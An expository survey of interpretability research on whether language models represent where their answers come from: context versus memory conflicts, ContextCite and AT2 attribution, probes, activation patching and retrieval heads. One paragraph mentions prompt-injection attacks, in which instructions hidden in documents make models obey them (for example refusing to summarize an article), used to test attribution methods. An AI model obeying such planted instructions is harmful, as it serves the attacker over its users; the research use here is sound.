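# Whether language models track where their answers come from in the context

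## What would it mean for a model to track the source of its answer?

The content of a language model's answer can come from the context or from parametric knowledge. The context is everything in the prompt that the model can read when it answers, including instructions, documents, tool results and earlier turns of the conversation. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can recall without the context. Source tracking is an internal representation of where the content of an answer came from. A model that tracked its sources would represent a fact it had just read in a document differently from the same fact recalled from training, whether or not the difference showed in its text.

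The question matters in practice because assistants name sources. A reader who sees "according to document 2" takes it as evidence that the claim came from document 2. The reader checks the document, trusts the claim about as much as the document deserves, and expects that correcting the document will correct the next answer. That last expectation is wrong if the model recalled the claim from training and then picked a matching document, even though document 2 contains exactly the cited claim.

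*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) opens with Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer a nonexistent rule about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. Boer et al. argue that knowing where the answer came from would have let the airline verify it against official policy. The airline could have checked the answer without knowing its source, but nobody checks every answer. A signal that this one did not come from the policy documents would have shown that it needed checking.

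### How a prompt becomes an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which one Llama model splits into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (28 or 32 in the smaller models that researchers often study). Each layer revises every vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. Each run can draw only on the text so far and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

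Layers contain two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head compares a "query" vector for the current token with "key" vectors for that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings back a weighted mix of information from those positions. Heads cannot look ahead to later tokens. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one position at a time, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, credit them with much of the retrieval of stored facts. Leaving out some rescaling, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

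$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms.

So what the attention heads retrieve and what the MLPs recall end up in the same vector. If both favor the same answer, their sum does too, and it need not show which of them contributed. But the two contributions may point in somewhat different directions, and experiments would have to test whether that difference survives to the last layer.

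The same architecture allows a model to name a source in two ways. Suppose a model gives an answer and names its source one sentence later. Attention heads at the later position can attend to the hidden states at the answer's position, so a record of the source made there could feed the report. They can also attend to the document again and match it against the answer, which can produce the same citation.

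### One answer, several ways to reach it

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and then asks for the capital of Uganda. The model outputs the same answer, "Kampala", whether attention heads copied the name from the sentence, MLPs supplied it from training as they would have without the sentence, or both added to the token's score.

Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested whether models answer from context or from memory by making the two conflict. Their prompts put a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", before the question. An answer of "London" shows that the model followed the context, and "Warsaw" shows that it followed memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. On average,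 the models gave the remembered capital on 30% of prompts. Without the false statement, all but the smallest models recalled the right capital at least 85% of the time, so for these models the false statement usually did conflict with memory.

But results vary widely around this average. In Qwen3-14B, the share of remembered answers changed by 95 percentage points when a plain question was replaced with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", even though the false statement stayed the same. Further training after the initial phase moved some model families towards memory and others towards the context. A result from the conflict test therefore may not hold for the Uganda prompt, where the sentence is true and the two sources agree. A model that answers "London" for Poland may still rely mostly on memory when it answers "Kampala" for Uganda.

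### Support, influence, representation and report

Four questions about the Uganda prompt are easy to run together:

- Support: is the sentence good evidence for the answer?
- Influence: would the model have answered differently, or less confidently, without the sentence?
- Representation: does the model's internal state carry information about that influence?
- Report: does the model state, in a citation or when asked, that it relied on the sentence?

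Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next. The sentence about Kampala supports the answer "Kampala" however the model produced it. But if the model learned the fact so well in training that deleting the sentence changes neither the answer nor its probability, the sentence supports the answer without influencing it.

A sentence in the context can influence a model's answer without the model representing that it did. Suppose an attention head copies "Kampala" forward from the sentence and the model's confidence rises, but the resulting hidden state is the same one that recall would have produced. The model then has no trace of having used the sentence. A model may also have a trace but fail to report it. Its hidden states may differ reliably between capitals it read and capitals it recalled, yet when asked where it got the capital, it may write that this is common knowledge.

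A passage can also influence an answer without supporting it. Suppose the prompt instead mentions that Entebbe was Uganda's seat of government in colonial times, and the model misreads this and answers "Entebbe". A model with no internal record of where its answer came from can still write "according to the document" because it finds a matching sentence there. On the Uganda prompt, such a report might even be true. An accurate report is therefore weak evidence of source tracking when guessing from the text would have produced the same report. Research on how people judge whether they read something or imagined it faces the same difficulty.

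### Corroborative and contributive attribution

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gave support and influence their standard names. Two research communities had been using the word "attribution" for unrelated things. People who build citation systems meant finding a source that backs up a statement, which the paper calls corroborative attribution. People who study training data meant finding the examples that caused a model to produce the statement, which the paper calls contributive attribution.

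In their definition, a corroborative evaluator takes a piece of the output and a source, and returns 1 if the source corroborates the piece and 0 otherwise. "Corroborates" can mean that the source contains the same words, that the output paraphrases it, or that the output follows from it logically. An older test they discuss is whether a person would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. The definition doesn't refer to the model that produced the output, so the same sentences would corroborate "Kampala" if a different model or a person had written it.

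A contributive evaluator is specific to one model. It scores how much a source mattered to that model's output, from 0 to 1, by comparing against a counterfactual without the source. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, so their counterfactual is a model trained without the source. In an appendix, they suggest the version relevant here, in which the counterfactual is what the model would have output without the source in its context.

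They also offer two ways to score the difference. The first is based on the meaning of the new output. In their example, the model answers a question about the Moon's diameter with "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the original claim no longer follows, but if the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", it did not. The second score is based on how probable the original answer remains. The two scores can differ on the Uganda prompt. Suppose the model gives "Kampala" a probability of 0.99 with the sentence and 0.80 without it (invented figures). The first score is zero because the output has not changed, but the second shows a drop. Influence, as defined above, includes lower confidence, so the sentence counts as an influence here.

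Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction between corroborative and contributive attribution to context in *ContextCite*. They point out that when a model misreads a passage, a corroborative method may return nothing, because nothing in the context supports the false answer, whereas a contributive method should find the misread passage. When a model answers from training alone, a contributive method should attribute the answer to no part of the context, even if many passages agree with it. "According to document 2" passes the corroborative test whenever document 2 contains the claim. A reader who also takes the phrase as an account of how the model produced the claim is assuming citation faithfulness, meaning that the model used the cited passage to produce it.

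### Reading a hidden state and changing one

Researchers can test whether the context influences a model's answer by editing the prompt. Testing whether the model represents the answer's source requires examining its hidden states, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from those states while the model stays unchanged. To look for source tracking, a researcher would collect hidden states from prompts where the model could only have read the answer in the context and from prompts where it could only have recalled it from training. They would label each state by source, train the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest.

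High accuracy on the held-out prompts shows that the information is present, though even this conclusion needs care. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted considerable information from networks with randomised weights, and others in which a flexible probe memorised its training labels. One check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels and see how much worse it does.

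The larger limitation is that a probe can find information the model never uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model answered incorrectly, compared with about 2% by chance.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) found a similar gap in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* They gave models the same false claim with different stated authority, such as that the grass is "definitely" purple or that an "unverified rumor" says it is. Models followed the context far more often with the more authoritative wording. On facts about states and countries, a direction in the hidden states learned from one set of facts separated high from low authority in the other almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.995 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But changing the hidden states along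 that direction barely affected which source the model followed. The largest effect of any intervention was 0.038, while changing the wording shifted the choice by 0.45 to 0.49. They edited only one layer at a time in this experiment, so the null result may partly reflect a weak intervention. On questions about colours, they learned the direction on the same task and edited eight layers. Swapping values between high- and low-authority prompts then reproduced 30% to 68% of the shift, depending on the model.

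Tests of use come in two main forms. Ablation removes or disables something to see what changes. It can delete a passage from the prompt, or replace the output of an attention head with zeros or with its average value. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching for most purposes, because a researcher can choose two prompts that differ in one respect and so test only that difference. For the Uganda prompt the steps would be:

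1. Run the model on a version that names Gulu, another Ugandan city, as the capital, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original version, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one.
3. See whether the answer moves from "Kampala" towards "Gulu".

If it does, that head's output was enough to carry the name from the passage into the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that showing an activation is sufficient for a behaviour differs from showing it is necessary. Their simplest example is an OR gate, in which either of two components can produce the result alone. Disabling just one leaves the result unchanged, so a search for necessary components finds neither. Something similar happens in real models when researchers disable certain heads and backup heads take over. In one study, the backup heads made up about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is usually still visible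 if the researcher measures probabilities and not just the final word.

The Uganda prompt can behave like an OR gate: either the sentence or the model's memory is enough to produce "Kampala", so removing just one of them leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by using facts the model doesn't know or passages that contradict what it does know. This gives them clean labels, but for cases unlike the ordinary one, where the passage and memory agree. Boer and his co-authors did test questions that a model could answer from either source, and their probe classed 87.1% of the answers as coming from the context. The models had already answered those questions correctly without the passage, so a test that looks only for a changed answer would detect almost no influence from it.

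## How can we measure which part of a prompt an answer depended on?

The direct way to find out whether a passage influenced an answer is to delete the passage and run the model again. Researchers call this leave-one-out attribution when they do it for each passage in turn. Deleting a passage can make the original answer less probable without changing the answer the model gives, so researchers check both.

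Leave-one-out needs one run per passage, which means many runs when the passages are single sentences. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872. Leave-one-out also removes only one passage at a time, so it can't show what happens when several are removed together. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead removes a random selection of about half the context in each run.

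### ContextCite step by step

ContextCite first splits the context into parts called sources. These are usually sentences, though documents, paragraphs or single words also work. For a context with $d$ sources, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random subset of the sources, keeping each one with probability one half. Record it as a vector $v$ with a 1 for every source that stays and a 0 for every source that goes.
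2. Run the model on the shortened prompt and compute $f(v)$, the probability it gives to the original answer, word for word.
3. Convert this probability to a logit, $g(v) = \ln \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$.
4. Repeat with new subsets, 32 times or more.
5. Fit a linear model to the results: $\hat{g}(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_d v_d$.
6. Read each weight $w_i$ as the score of source $i$.

The logit is used because a linear model can predict any number, while probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Logits have no such limits. For example, a probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a probability of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94.

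Thirty-two runs are too few to fit a hundred weights by ordinary regression, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a kind of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because any one statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ sources out of $d$ matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log d$, so a much longer context needs only a few more runs. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. A fit from 32 runs put most of the weight on two sentences and predicted the effect of further deletions well.

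The same runs can attribute a single sentence of the answer if the researcher computes the probability of that sentence given the answer so far. But this can miss indirect sources, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues show with the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the birth year, which remains in the first sentence even when the document is removed, so the second sentence may get no source at all. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this kind of indirect dependence in conversations by tracing recursively, from an answer to an earlier turn and from that turn to whatever it depended on. With ContextCite as the scoring method, each step takes 64 runs over the whole conversation, compared with one for methods that read attention weights.

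Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbors. If the context reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. Some of the measured effect then comes from the changed meaning of a sentence that is still in the prompt.

### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests, both based on further deletions. The top-k log-probability drop deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sources together and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer $R$ falls:

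$$\text{drop}_k = \ln p(R \mid \text{full context}) - \ln p(R \mid \text{context without the top } k)$$

A larger drop means that the method found sources that mattered more.

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, also tests the scores of lower-ranked sources. Researchers draw new random subsets of the sources and predict the answer's probability under each subset by adding up the scores of the sources in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. A method that orders all the subsets correctly scores 1, and one with no predictive value scores about 0.

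On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) repeated both tests in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. With Llama-3-8B, ContextCite had an LDS of 0.97 on TyDi QA, 0.94 on news summaries and 0.87 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents. TokenShapley, which scores passages from the similarity of hidden states, had an LDS of 0.39, 0.26 and 0.12 on the same datasets.

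These results somewhat overstate how well ContextCite performs because, as Trinh and colleagues argue, each test favors the methods that resemble it. ContextCite fits its weights to predict the effects of random deletions, which the LDS measures, while leave-one-out searches for the single most damaging deletion, which the top-1 drop measures. On TyDi QA with Qwen3-8B, ContextCite narrowly beat AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, on LDS (0.96 to 0.94) but lost clearly on top-1 drop (61.66 to 99.75). A high LDS shows that the scores predict the effects of deletions, but checking whether they identify the cause of an answer requires cases where the cause is already known.

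Prompt injections come close to this. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the model obeys it. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score 90 times. It did the same in 90% of 20 hand-written attacks on Phi-3-mini. In one apparent miss, an injection was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and it did. ContextCite attributed the refusal mainly to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire, but the model refused to discuss that sentence even without the injection.

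### Predicting deletions from attention

ContextCite needs a new set of runs for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, pay most of the cost once per model. Their method, AT2, starts from attention weights, which the model computes anyway as it writes. Adding up the weights of all heads gives unreliable results because heads do different jobs, so AT2 learns how far to trust each one:

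$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention from the answer to source $s$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every prompt. AT2 learns them through ablation, masking random parts of the context in many training examples and adjusting the coefficients until the scores predict how the answer's probability changes.

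Training AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each takes about 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite would need the same number of runs to attribute 2,000 answers, so AT2 takes less computation for anyone who needs to attribute more than that. Once trained, AT2 scores a new answer in less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

AT2 did about as well on both tests as ContextCite-style ablation with many runs per answer, both on Llama-3.1-8B and on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand. AT2 could also trace a reasoning model's final answer back to sentences in its reasoning.

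AT2 scores sources using the model's attention weights, which show where heads fetched information from while the model was writing. The researchers fitted the coefficients that combine these weights into a score. Their experiments don't show that the model tracks sources, because they don't test whether it computes this score itself or keeps a record of the source in its hidden states. The same limit applies to methods that attribute an answer using a single well-chosen head.

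Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the computation in another way, with a guarantee on the error. They assume that the answer's score responds smoothly as the model gradually masks parts of the context, a condition they call stability. Their algorithm can then estimate every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, using a number of model evaluations that grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. This number doesn't depend on the length of the context, and they prove that no algorithm of the same general kind can do much better. So far they have tested it only on a small Llama model with 12 short passages, where direct deletion may be faster. The method also shares a limit of leave-one-out, which measures only the effect of deleting one part of the context at a time.

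### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose two retrieved documents, A and B, both contain the answer to a question. The table gives invented probabilities for the model's answer under each possible deletion and the predictions of a linear fit without the LASSO penalty.

| Documents in the context | Probability of the answer | Logit | Logit predicted by the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.13 |
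| A only | 0.94 | 2.75 | 1.56 |
| B only | 0.94 | 2.75 | 1.56 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.01 |

Leave-one-out shows almost no effect for A or B. Deleting either one lowers the logit by only 0.19, from 2.94 to 2.75, but deleting both lowers it by 5.14, and the model will then probably get the question wrong.

The linear fit does much better. Its weight for A is the average logit with A minus the average logit without it:

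$$w_A = \frac{2.94 + 2.75}{2} - \frac{2.75 - 2.20}{2} \approx 2.57$$

A and B get the same weight. This weight averages two very different effects, because deleting A causes a drop of 0.19 when B is present and 4.95 when B is absent. ContextCite's random deletions detect the second effect because a quarter of the subsets contain neither document.

But a linear model assumes that A adds the same amount whether or not B is there, which is false here. Its predictions are off by 1.19 in every row. It predicts a probability of 0.83 with one document and 0.27 with neither, when the true figures are 0.94 and 0.10. In the ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this kind of failure when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking the fit against some held-out deletions, for instance with the LDS. In this example, the LDS would not reveal the problem, because the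 fit puts the four rows in the right order and so has a perfect rank correlation. Scores of 0.19 for each document would also get a perfect LDS. The top-k drop is more informative, but only if $k$ is large enough. It is 0.01 for one document and 2.25 for both.

More copies make the scores smaller still. If any one of $n$ copies is enough for the answer, deleting a copy matters only when all the others are missing, which happens in one random subset out of $2^{n-1}$. The linear fit therefore gives each copy half of the full effect when there are two copies, a quarter when there are three, and a sixteenth when there are five. Shapley values, which average a source's contribution over every order of adding the sources, would divide the full effect equally among the copies. They require a lot of computation to calculate exactly, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local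 Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that one step of its Shapley-style method treats documents as independent, although documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) measured how often long documents, such as reports and financial filings, repeat the facts needed to answer a question. In one benchmark, 19.5% of test questions needed a fact that also appeared outside the passage the benchmark lists as evidence. That is probably an undercount, since two human reviewers who rechecked a sample found copies that the original annotation had missed.

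They then tested four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on questions whose evidence appeared more than once in a six-page prompt, and covered up that evidence. When they covered only the listed passage, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, 20% to 53% did. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct in the first test but not in the second. For these answers, a researcher who covered a single passage would wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on the fact in the document. The percentages are rough because each model contributed only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect was much larger than that of covering random text of the same area.

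On these prompts, ContextCite split the score among the copies much as the example predicts. Yuan and colleagues ran it with 128 ablations on a text-only model. When the fact appeared more than once, the listed passage got about a third of the score it got when the fact appeared only once, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The copies' scores added up to about what a single passage would have scored. A user who looks only at the top few sources could miss all the copies.

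Trinh and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-32B on cybersecurity questions with six relevant passages each. The passage that ContextCite ranked first produced 57% of the full context's accuracy gain when given alone. Deleting it from the full context reduced that gain by only 7%, presumably because the model could use the other five passages instead.

### A fact the model already knows

Now suppose the model learned the fact in training, so that it gives the answer a probability of 0.90 with neither document. The other rows of the table stay the same. Deleting both documents now lowers the logit by only 0.75, compared with 5.14 before, and the linear fit attributes 0.37 to each document. The answer stays the same whichever documents are deleted. Attention heads could still have copied it from document A in the original run. As with the Uganda prompt, the model can recall the answer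 without A, so deleting A can't show what the model did when A was present.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by controlling what the models had learned. They trained Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents and compared each model before and after. Without any context, the training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. They built contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each context had three passages from the training documents and three from documents left out of the training, shuffled and edited to read as one text. They scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM, which combines leave-one-out with a test of each passage on its own.

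After training, the scores of the three methods that rely on the answer's probability shifted down, as the example suggests, while TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. The rankings also changed. Their agreement before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 when the rankings are identical.

The study treats this as a failure because it assumes that a passage which helps answer a question still contributes when the model also knows its content. But if contributing means influencing the answer, the scores should change, because the model now needs the passage less. Noise may also explain the low agreement. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on this measure, and AttriBoT and TracLLM scored 0.34 to 0.36 on the two smaller models. This suggests that their rankings were largely random, at least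 for passages this similar in relevance.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate passages the model had trained on from passages it hadn't. They used only questions the model had learned to answer without context. They labeled passages with little effect as trained on, assuming the model already knew them. Guessing would be right half the time, and the best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B.

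This is good evidence that a low score doesn't identify what the model knows, since an irrelevant or repeated passage gets a low score too. It is weaker evidence about whether the methods measure influence correctly, because the labels record which collection a passage came from, which may not match what the model used. The trained model could already answer these questions from memory, so all six passages may have had little influence, whichever collection they came from.

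### What a removal test can settle

A large drop after deleting a passage is good evidence that the passage influenced the answer, as long as the deletion didn't garble the rest of the text. A small drop is hard to interpret, because the passage may have been irrelevant, repeated elsewhere or already known to the model. Deleting every copy of a fact rules out repetition. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model search the document for other statements of the fact. Their method recovered 78% of the difference between covering one passage and covering all the copies that annotators had marked. Researchers can rule out memory by asking about facts the model didn't already know.

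Even a complete set of deletions can't show which of two identical passages the model used. If A and B state the same fact, the probabilities in the table would be the same whether the model copied it from A, from B or from both. A removal test measures whether the model needed a passage to produce its answer, but a model can use a passage it didn't need. The probe in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* may have detected this kind of use when it classed most answers available from both memory and context as contextual.

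Researchers often judge a model's report about its sources by removing the source it named and checking whether the answer changes. This test can mark a true report as false. Suppose a model names document A as its source, and its attention heads did copy the answer from there. If the model also learned the fact in training, or document B repeats it, deleting A barely changes the answer. To tell the true report from a lucky guess, researchers have to trace the information through the model while A is still in the prompt.

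## Which attention heads fetch an answer from the prompt?

If a model copies a name from document A, the name has to pass through one or more attention heads, and their attention weights show which positions they read from. So these weights might show things that deleting parts of the prompt can't, such as which of two identical documents the model used. But a model like Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and most of them aren't involved in fetching answers.

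### The needle test and the retrieval score

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified the attention heads that fetch an answer from the prompt and named them retrieval heads. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. They checked that the models couldn't answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt.

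As the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's highest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copies:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied.

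Suppose the needle is "Ines hid the spare key under Tom's bucket", each of the eight words is one token, and the model repeats the whole sentence. One head attends most to the matching word in the needle when the model writes "spare", "key", "under" and "bucket", but not when it writes the other four. Its score is 4/8, or 0.5. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1. A head that scored 0.5 on one test in five and zero on the others would just reach it.

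In the tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. A long-context version of Llama-2-7B had 12 heads that copied something from every needle. Weaker heads copied only certain phrases.

Models derived from the same base model share their retrieval heads. Head scores in a base model and its variants had a correlation above 0.8, whether further training had extended the context length or taught the model to chat. Between families the correlation was below 0.1, so researchers have to find the heads again for each family. The low correlation doesn't mean that the families retrieve in different ways, because head numbers are arbitrary and head 7 in one family has no reason to match head 7 in another.

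When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. With a few heads masked, the models left out details of the needle, and with more masked, they made up fluent but false answers. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B's score by up to 23.1%. Masking made little difference when Mistral answered general test questions directly, presumably from memory, but it hurt performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first and had to refer back to the question.

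The heads that pass the copying test vary a lot from one token to the next, which these averages don't show. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads passed at a typical token, but 238 passed at one or more tokens. Only 28% of the heads that passed at either of two consecutive tokens passed at both. Masking whichever heads were active at a given token hurt performance more than masking the same number from a fixed list of top scorers.

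As Lin and colleagues masked more of the active heads, other heads started copying, including several from the fixed list. This is another case of the backup behavior that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about. Even so, accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were masked.

### Fetching without copying

The retrieval score counts only exact copies. It gives no credit to a head that finds a passage which the model then paraphrases or reasons from. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore score each head by how much attention flows from the question to the relevant passages:

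$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{s \in D^*} A_h(t \to s)$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the passages labeled relevant, and $A_h(t \to s)$ is head $h$'s attention weight from token $t$ to token $s$.

They averaged this over 70 questions about long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads were also among the top 32 by the original score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 original heads did much less damage, even though researchers had used the needle test to select them.

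The query-focused heads also work as a search tool. When Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by the attention of 16 such heads, the top ten included 91.8% of the relevant passages, compared with 85.3% for a similar method using all heads and 77.6% for Stella, a dedicated search model. But the QRscore uses attention from the question, before the model has written its answer. A high score suggests that a passage is relevant, which is closer to support than to influence, because the model could still answer from memory.

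### Scoring what a head writes

Both scores measure which words a head attends to, but not what it writes into the hidden state. Two heads that attend to the same word can write different things. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) based a method called LOCOS on this distinction.

Suppose a long prompt mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who has been to Paris. The model needs the clue "Eiffel Tower" to answer "Yuki". In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, head A puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing that favors "Yuki". Head B puts only 0.08 there but writes a vector that makes "Yuki" more likely. A method based on attention would select A, while LOCOS selects B.

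LOCOS relies on the fact that each token in the vocabulary has a direction in the space of hidden states. The further the last hidden state points in that direction, the more probable the token. The contribution of position $j$ through one head is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, \left(u_y \cdot W_O v_j\right)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention to position $j$, $W_O v_j$ is the vector it would write from that position at full attention, and $u_y$ is the direction of the answer token $y$. In the illustration, $\phi$ is about 0 for head A and 1.3 for head B.

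A head could also boost "Yuki" whichever tokens it attends to, for instance because it boosts names in general. To cancel this out, LOCOS adds up the needle's contributions and subtracts what ordinary text of the same length would contribute. The head's final score is this difference averaged over many answer tokens.

Gema and colleagues tested the heads on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share few or no words. They disabled each head by replacing its query vector with an average one, so that the query no longer held anything specific to the prompt. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads disabled. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the correct answer.

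| How the researchers chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L afterwards |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Random | close to 0.401 |
| Retrieval score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Retrieval score, measured on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| LOCOS with attention in place of $\phi$ | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Much of the improvement comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the prompt, since the version that uses only attention also does far better than the retrieval score. Measuring each head's output as well helped further on three of the six models and made little difference on two. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version found heads that were more damaging to disable. Disabling 20 of them lowered performance to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the version that also measures output.

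This test could be circular. LOCOS selects heads that push towards the right answer, so disabling them should hurt performance whether or not they retrieve anything. To check this, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which push towards the answer mainly from positions outside the needle. Performance stayed near the baseline. Disabling the top heads also left the models' arithmetic and recall of facts from training close to normal.

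The results were less consistent on other long-context tasks. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, disabling the LOCOS heads cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. But in both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1-32B, disabling the original retrieval heads lowered accuracy on MuSiQue more than disabling the LOCOS heads did. The LOCOS heads matter as a group. When the researchers ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two or three of the top ten were also in the LOCOS top ten.

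Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to train models. They masked the heads, collected answers from the masked model and the normal one, and trained the normal model to prefer its own answers. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a benchmark with 128,000-token prompts from 46.40 to 48.68. Repeating the procedure with the same number of other heads masked raised it to 47.19, so about a third of the gain may not depend on retrieval heads.

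Training against masked retrieval heads raised Llama's score for ranking passages by relevance from 13.73 to 18.16, while all four control methods lowered it. It also raised Llama's score for writing answers with citations from 3.09 to 5.25, which is still very low. On Qwen3-8B, masking random heads instead worked slightly better at this length. Ma and Okazaki attribute the method's weaker effect on this model to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads. Llama's better citations don't show that it keeps track of its sources, because a model that finds the right passage more often will cite better anyway.

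### Separate components for context and memory

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuits, or sets of attention heads and MLPs, that answer extractive questions, whose answers appear word for word in the context. They made two sets of 1,000 prompts. In the first, they replaced the true answer in the passage with a similar one, so that the Space Needle was in New York instead of Seattle, and the model answered from the context. In the second, they replaced the true answer with something meaningless, such as a dash, and the model answered from memory.

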